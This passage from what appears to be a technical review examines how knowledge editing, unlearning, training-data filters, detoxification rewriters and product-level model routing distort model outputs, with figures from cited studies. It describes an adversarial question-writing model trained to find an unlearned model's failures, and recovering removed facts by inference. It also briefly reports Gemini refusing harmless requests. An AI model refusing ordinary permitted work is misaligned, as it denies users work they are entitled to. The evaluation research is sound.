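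In longer answers, a model can also contradict its own edit. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) calls this epistemic dissonance and uses a model judge to detect it. The answer must state the new fact as true, then explicitly deny it and never return to it. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. No, that is wrong, because it stands in Paris" would count. If the model then settled on Rome again, the answer would count as a recovery. A test that checked only the first sentence would pass both answers.

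Reasoning models can also make errors in their written reasoning. *CRANE* (2026) studies edits to reasoning models that handle both images and text. Its judge reads the full reasoning and checks, among other things, whether the model used the intermediate fact that a multi-step question depends on. Testing only the final answer can't distinguish a model that has absorbed the edit from one that reasons from the old fact and inserts the new name at the end.

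### How unlearning methods work

Editing trains a model to give a new answer, while unlearning mostly trains it to avoid an old one. What the model says instead after unlearning depends partly on the method. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of three broad types.

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training by making the forgotten text less probable. The method GAKL minimises

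$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\bigl[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\bigl[\text{KL}\bigr]$$

where KL measures how far the altered model's predictions have moved from the baseline's on retained text. The first term has no lower limit, since a probability can always get closer to zero, so training that runs too long can wreck the model. LLMU also uses gradient ascent, along with ordinary training on retained text. In addition, it trains the model to answer forbidden prompts with unrelated responses.

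**Preference-based unlearning** treats the answers to be forgotten as replies that people dislike. It lowers their probability relative to the baseline and makes smaller updates once that probability has fallen far, which makes the method more stable. The version in this study, NPOGD, also trains on retained text.

**Activation perturbation** disturbs the model's activations on forgotten material, much like the circuit breaking described earlier. The method here is RMU.

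### Knowledge holes

Ko and colleagues define a knowledge hole as a sensible question whose answer is not in the forgotten material, and which the baseline model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly. They searched for holes in two places.

The test for lost knowledge close to the forgotten material used harmless questions, which a language model wrote from keywords in the forgotten texts. If a forgotten text explained how to mix chemicals for a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. After filtering, 161 questions remained for the three methods that removed harmful advice and 105 for RMU, which removed hazardous biology.

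To find more distant holes, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. A judge gave invalid questions a score of 0 and valid questions a higher score the worse the unlearned model's answer was, up to 10 for gibberish. Bonuses for variety discouraged the question writer from repeating itself. The researchers kept the questions that scored 10, then removed near-duplicates and any answerable from the forgotten material. This left 75 to 350 questions per method.

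A judge then rated the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the share that received a 1, the lowest rating, along with MMLU accuracy.

| Method | Nearby questions | Distant questions | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.2% |
| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% | 57.4% |

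Before unlearning, none of the nearby questions and at most 1% of the distant ones received a score of 1. MMLU scores fell by no more than about 2 points, so a developer who relied on them would have seen little wrong with a model that failed three-quarters of the nearby questions.

The 98.7% is 74 out of 75 questions, and the search kept only questions that the model had already failed. The figure therefore shows that such failures exist, but it does not measure how often users of an RMU model would encounter them.

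The nearby figures are closer to a failure rate, because the researchers wrote those questions without looking at how the unlearned models answered. But they built the questions from the vocabulary of forbidden texts, and ordinary users may rarely ask questions like these.

Some of the second set is also closer to the target than "distant" suggests. For the three methods that removed harmful advice, the search reached cooking, folklore and entertainment. For RMU, it mostly found questions about viruses, vaccines and related research, which are close to hazardous biology. These RMU results are consistent with the damage near the target that Rinberg and colleagues found.

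The size of the effect also varies between training runs. When Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU three times with a different form of training, 58% to 61% of answers to distant questions got the lowest rating, depending on the judge. Answers to nearby questions averaged 5.2 out of 10, with a standard deviation of about 2.

### What a fluency check would have caught

Many of the failures were obvious from the output. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GAKL model wrote "here" over and over. On distant questions, the average fluency ratings for GAKL, NPOGD and RMU were between 1.04 and 1.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. A simple fluency check would have caught these answers if its prompts had included those questions.

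LLMU's answers to distant questions, by contrast, averaged 2.69 for fluency but only 1.07 for relevance. One reply to a question about losing weight began "Ah, the smell of freedom is so sweet, like sugarcane in Cuba". The method had trained the model to give unrelated responses to forbidden prompts, and the model may have learned to give them to other prompts too.

The search favoured gibberish because it kept only questions that earned the full reward, and only gibberish answers could earn it. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often unlearned models give fluent but false answers. An evaluator could look for those answers by rewarding the questions that produce them, using an answer key to identify false ones.

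The holes were hard to repair. Ko and colleagues retrained the LLMU model on the questions they had found, using two methods. Harmful answers returned on 10% of the original prompts with one method and 90% with the other, and a new search found more holes in both cases. They also tried adding the failed questions to the retained material and unlearning again from the start. They did this three times, and each time the search found a new set of questions on which at least 87% of answers got the lowest rating.

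### Fluent answers that are false

Most evidence of fluent falsehoods after unlearning comes from individual examples, which show how models go wrong but not how often. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that suppresses facts by steering the model as it generates text. Some of the answers it reports replaced the forgotten fact with a plausible but false one. Others named the right person but gave no information about them. On one yes-or-no question, one model falsely answered "no", and another answered "yes" but supported it with a made-up book title.

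The paper's explanation is similar to the one for edited models. Steering moves the model away from the remembered object but leaves the subject and relation in place. The model still encodes that the answer should be a book by this author, so it names one.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives examples from TOFU, a benchmark in which models are trained on facts about invented authors and then made to forget them. After unlearning, the researchers asked which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. One model answered that she writes in English and has her work translated into Taiwanese to keep its native flavour. Another also answered English, but said the translations were into Chinese. The paper describes such answers as keeping fragments of the truth or adding implausible details. A third method produced a garbled sentence, so the same request can lead to a fluent answer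 or an obviously broken one.

Removing knowledge from a model can also make it change the subject. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) stores knowledge of the Harry Potter books in a separate part of the network that developers can switch off. With that part off, the model was given the first book's opening line, about Mr. and Mrs. Dursley of Privet Drive, and continued with a report on a city council meeting. The paper counts this as a success because the text is coherent and mentions nothing from the books. On a separate test of forgetting, the model also matched one retrained without the books. But someone who had never heard of Harry Potter could still continue a sentence about a proud couple, so the change of subject goes beyond forgetting the books.

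According to *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), which credits the point to Tan and colleagues, aggressive unlearning makes a model less useful, while cautious unlearning lets it make up false information to replace what was removed. Their remedy is to train the model to say something like "I'm not sure" in place of the forgotten fact. *Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists hallucinated and misleading outputs as common side effects of unlearning in models that handle images.

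Admitting ignorance is better for users than giving a false answer, but a score that checks only whether the forgotten fact is missing gives both the same result. An evaluator could instead separately count replies that openly decline, give the forgotten fact, assert something false or are unreadable.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model has lost the fact. The model may still assign the true answer a fair probability and produce it on another attempt. It may also be able to infer the fact from others. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* that unlearned models could often recover a removed fact by combining related ones. For example, a model that can no longer directly name Alice's mother may still be able to name Alice's father and the woman he married.

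After unlearning, a model can still reach a conclusion that the developer tried to prevent. This is the reverse of the ripple problem, where an edited model fails to draw an inference the developer wanted. Wang, Niu and colleagues also remove selected facts that support the unwanted conclusion, and report that the model forgets more deeply and remains useful. Those supporting facts may be harmless and useful in themselves, so an evaluator has to decide in advance which of them the model is allowed to lose.

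## Filters on training data and on outputs

A filter on the training data is meant to keep a model from learning what unlearning would otherwise have to remove. Other filters leave the model unchanged and either rewrite a finished text or send the user's request to a different model.

### Harmless documents that a data filter removes

The simplest data filter is a list of banned words. An early large dataset filtered this way is C4, a collection of English web pages from April 2019 used to train models such as T5. Its makers dropped very short pages, placeholder text and any page with even one word from a public list of obscene terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version made without the word list.

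| | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
| With the word list | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |
| Removed by the list | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |

The list removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. This is expected from a rule that rejects a whole page for a single listed word, because longer pages are more likely to contain one.

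Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist disproportionately removed text in dialects such as African American English and text about LGBTQ+ people. They didn't train one model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text, so their audit can't show how the missing text changed any model's answers.

One study found a link between the tone of training text and a model's answers. A question-answering model built on T5 was more favourable to Jewish people than to Arab people. In C4, the web text used to train T5, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the New York Times and absent in those from Al Jazeera. A filter that changes the mix of sources might therefore change how favourable a model's answers are to a group, even if it removes no particular fact.

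O'Brien and colleagues built their biology filter more carefully. They had a Llama model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers related to biological threats and then recheck each term. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its uses were in those papers rather than in general biology papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, including "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

On labelled test documents, the list caught 98% of the targets, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were targets. The share of flagged documents that are not targets must be higher in real training data, because more than a third of the test documents were targets and very few web pages are. One version of the filter removed only the flagged documents that a classifier rated more likely than not to be dangerous. It removed 0.94% of the main training set, compared with 8.42% for the strict filter.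 If the classifier was right, about eight in nine of the documents that the strict filter removed were harmless.

Adding a classifier doesn't guarantee precision, because the result depends on the threshold. For their milder filter, O'Brien and colleagues removed a document if the classifier gave any part of it more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. Random samples of what this filter removed include:

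- an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the organisers cancelled because of COVID-19
- a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave
- a programmer's question about protecting code from copying
- an answer about modifying amoxicillin to work against resistant bacteria

Losing the basketball entry probably does little harm. The amoxicillin answer is more worrying, because a model trained on fewer such texts may answer questions about antibiotics less accurately, and a general exam would barely reveal the gap.

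### What the tests of filtered models covered

O'Brien and colleagues found little change on general benchmarks. The general score here averages MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| | Threat-related biology | General score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 39.7% | 56.1% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter | 29.9% | 55.5% | 43.2% |
| Milder filter | 30.4% | 57.9% | 44.8% |

Guessing would give about 25% on the biology questions, so both filters removed most of what the model knew about the target. The filters seem to have done little damage elsewhere. But when the researchers tested harmless biology separately, they used high-school and college questions and left out virology and medical genetics, which overlapped too much with the target. Rinberg and colleagues found that unlearning damaged knowledge of subjects that close to the target.

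The models in these tests had no training as chatbots, and they only had to choose an answer or predict a word. The results therefore can't show whether a filtered model would admit ignorance, invent something or change the subject when asked for a written explanation. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may affect behaviour in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure.

Some of the lost knowledge may be easy to restore. When the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well even on threat-related questions. This is a weakness of the filter as a safeguard, but it suggests that the models had lost facts but could still understand text about the subject. If a model had lost too much knowledge of antibiotics, a developer could supply it with reference documents.

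Filtering out toxic text may work less well than filtering out facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models that had seen it. One proposed explanation is that a model needs some familiarity with abuse to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this explanation holds for general tendencies such as rudeness, but not for precise facts that appear in only a few documents.

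### How detoxification works

Detoxification means rewriting an abusive text to remove the abuse while keeping the rest of the message. Some systems write a new sentence while a toxicity classifier guides the choice of words. Others blank out the words that make the classifier label the text toxic and have a language model fill the gaps.

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) used the gap-filling approach in *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, replacing words until the classifier's label changed. Even this can alter more than the insult, as in one example where the software replaced an obscenity but also changed "you" to "they", so the sentence was about someone else. They added a second pass that estimates which replacements affected the label, then starts again and makes only those.

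Researchers usually score a rewrite for toxicity removed, content kept and fluency. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, describe a common way to combine the three scores over *n* rewrites:

$$J=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}T_i\times C_i\times F_i$$

*T* is the probability that a classifier gives to the rewrite being non-toxic. *C* is the embedding similarity between the original and the rewrite. *F* is called fluency but measures how many short runs of characters the rewrite shares with a human-written version. Multiplying scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6 gives a rewrite 0.51 overall. Multiplication stops a system from making up for lost content with a perfect non-toxicity score, but the product doesn't show which score was low.

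Protasov and colleagues compared these scores with ratings by native speakers in nine languages, covering 20 systems and 100 toxic sentences per language. In five languages, including English, the character score had almost no correlation with the fluency ratings. There are many fluent ways to remove an insult, but the score is high only for those that resemble the human version.

Perplexity is also a flawed substitute for checking meaning, because it can be low even when a rewrite changes many words. In tests by Bhan and colleagues, ParaGeDi, a system that rewrites whole sentences, had the lowest perplexity on all three datasets, at 43% to 69% of the original's, but changed the most words. Its embedding similarity to the original was not the lowest, so some of the rewording was probably harmless paraphrase. The human raters ranked the rewrites only by toxicity, so their rankings don't show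 how much the meaning changed.

### Measuring the content that stays

A rewrite that leaves every insult in place has a perfect similarity to the original. To avoid rewarding this, Protasov and colleagues proposed a content score that also uses a human rewrite as a reference:

$$C=0.4\cos(v_{\text{input}},v_{\text{output}})+0.6\cos(v_{\text{output}},v_{\text{reference}})$$

If the original and the human rewrite have a similarity of 0.8, a system that copies the original scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88, while one that produces the human version scores 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.92. The better rewrite now scores higher, but only by 0.04.

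In five of the nine languages (Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi), plain similarity to the original agreed best with native speakers' judgments of whether the meaning was the same. Protasov and colleagues suggest the raters may have favoured rewrites that stayed close to the original wording. Such a preference could be a flaw in the ratings, but it could also mean that a human reference is just one person's choice of what to keep.

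In a separate comparison on unseen systems in six languages, the combined score matched people's judgments better than six general-purpose LLM judges did. Protasov and colleagues still recommend XCOMET, a family of models trained to assess translations, because these models take the original, the rewrite and the reference together as input.

Embeddings often miss small changes that reverse a claim, and the combined score doesn't solve this problem. It also needs a human rewrite of every text, which won't exist for live output.

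### Softening the writer's attitude

An angry customer might write, "The courier is an idiot and my parcel is three weeks late." Removing the insult should leave an angry complaint about a late parcel. "I would be grateful for an update on my parcel" is milder and doesn't mention the delay, while "Thank you for taking such care with my parcel" replaces the complaint with praise. All three rewrites are about a parcel, and none is toxic.

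Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, tested how well 17 models keep the writer's attitude. They selected 1,556 rude Chinese texts and dialogues that expressed frustration, and left out hate speech. A classifier then labelled each model's rewrite as still toxic, neutral (the complaint without the abuse) or polite. These are the results for four of the models:

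| Model | Content score, out of 100 | Polite | Still toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.1 | 4.8% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.8 | 14.6% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.5 | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.6 | 21.5% | 35.0% |

The content score is again an embedding similarity. It stayed between 92 and 96 for all 17 models, while the share of polite rewrites ranged from 5% to 22%. An evaluator who saw only the content scores could hardly have told that one model softened the writer's tone more than four times as often as another. GPT-o1 rarely softened texts but left many of them toxic. Llama 3 8B did badly on both measures, with more than half of its rewrites either polite or still toxic.

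The study measures softening, not reversal, because a polite complaint and a thank-you would both count as polite. The labels also come from a model that Wang and colleagues trained on their own dataset, so what it labels "neutral" reflects the judgment of three annotators. In a small check, people preferred the rewrite that kept the original attitude in 79 of 100 pairs. But they were asked which version better preserved the writer's intent, which favoured that choice. Someone trying to calm an argument might prefer the polite version.

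*AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026) found a similar loss of tone in Arabic. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrote 10,500 harmful social-media posts in Modern Standard Arabic and three dialects. Sentiment classifiers labelled 72–75% of the original posts as negative. The share fell to 49–60% for the rewrites in Standard Arabic, but only to 65–74% for those in dialect. A detoxifier should cause some of this fall, because insults are negative. The larger fall in Standard Arabic suggests that a formal style also softens the message.

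The rewrites also added material. Three native speakers checked 2,400 of them and found new content in 12% to 25%, depending on the model and the variety of Arabic. Embedding similarity did not reflect these additions. GPT-5's rewrites in Gulf Arabic had new content in 24.8% of cases, compared with 12.4% for Gemini's in Standard Arabic, yet GPT-5's had a slightly higher average similarity (0.930 versus 0.919).

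These figures probably understate the effect of an unchecked filter, because before the evaluation El-Haj had the models redo rewrites that failed quality control, including those that substantially changed or added to the meaning.

### Changes nobody asked for

Unwanted changes also appear when models rewrite text that isn't abusive. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), Chang, Schnabel and colleagues asked models to change up to three of four properties of a text: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They measured these properties with fixed formulas, so a judge's mistakes couldn't distort the results.

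Each text is a point *z* in a space with one dimension per property. If *z*₀ is the original, *z*\* the requested result and *ẑ* the actual one, their measure of side effects is

$$\text{side effects}=\frac{\text{length of the part of }(\hat z-z_0)\text{ at right angles to }(z^*-z_0)}{\text{length of }(\hat z-z_0)}$$

For example, a user asks for a text that is 0.3 harder to read and no more formal. The model makes it 0.3 harder to read but also 0.4 more formal. The text has moved 0.5 in total and 0.4 at right angles to the request, so the score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A perfect rewrite scores 0.

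The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median score of 0.718. A rewrite with that score changes the text about as much in ways the user didn't request as in ways they did. When users asked for harder text without mentioning formality, the model tended to make the text more formal too. It also did worse when asked for harder but less formal text than when asked for harder and more formal text, perhaps because difficult texts are usually formal.

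Telling the model not to change anything else didn't solve the problem. Generating many rewrites and keeping the best one helped, but took a lot of computation. Chang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a simpler, two-property version of the task. The average distance from the requested result fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but the side-effect score rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160.

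Part of the reason is that the untrained model copied the original word for word in 13% of cases. A copy has no side effects, but it also doesn't make the requested change. An evaluator of a rewriting filter therefore has to report whether the filter removed what it should have, or the filter that changes the least will look the most faithful.

None of the four properties concerns factual accuracy, so these results don't show how often rewriting makes a text false. But they suggest that a safety filter instructed to change only the tone may also change other features of the text.

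### Substitutions in deployed products

Outsiders who test a commercial product usually can't switch its filters off, so they depend more on what the company tells them. Three cases show how much what companies disclose can vary.

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini app asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 and got a racially diverse group. Google temporarily stopped the app from generating images of people. In a company post that month, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The app had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

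Google explained the error publicly after people complained, but that timing doesn't show whether the app had notified users earlier. Outsiders could see the error because they knew what the soldiers should look like. If they had requested images of someone walking a dog, they couldn't have told whether the variety came from the tuning or from the underlying model.

In a September 2025 post, OpenAI said it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that testing had begun, that the switch applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The switching was therefore disclosed, but this is weaker than a notice on every affected reply because a user has to suspect a switch before asking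 about it. An outsider could ask for the model's name after each message and record which topics caused a switch, but would need answers from the originally chosen model to see what the switch had changed.

Anthropic originally planned to weaken some of Claude Fable 5's answers invisibly. It chose instead to switch to a less capable model and notify users of its apps. The notice lets outsiders count how many harmless requests trigger a switch and compare the replies with replies to similar requests that don't trigger one.

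Without a notice, an outsider would have struggled to find the weakened answers. At the rate Anthropic expected (0.03% of traffic), someone sending ordinary requests at random would need about 10,000 to have a 95% chance of getting at least one weakened answer. Requests about building language models would produce them much more often, but a single weak answer could also occur by chance.

A benchmark average can hide the effect of a filter that sends some questions to a weaker model. Suppose the filter sends 1% of questions to a model that answers 60% of them correctly, when the usual model would have answered 80% correctly. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, but accuracy on the redirected questions falls by 20 points. A company can measure this drop directly, because it knows which requests its filter caught and can run them through both models.
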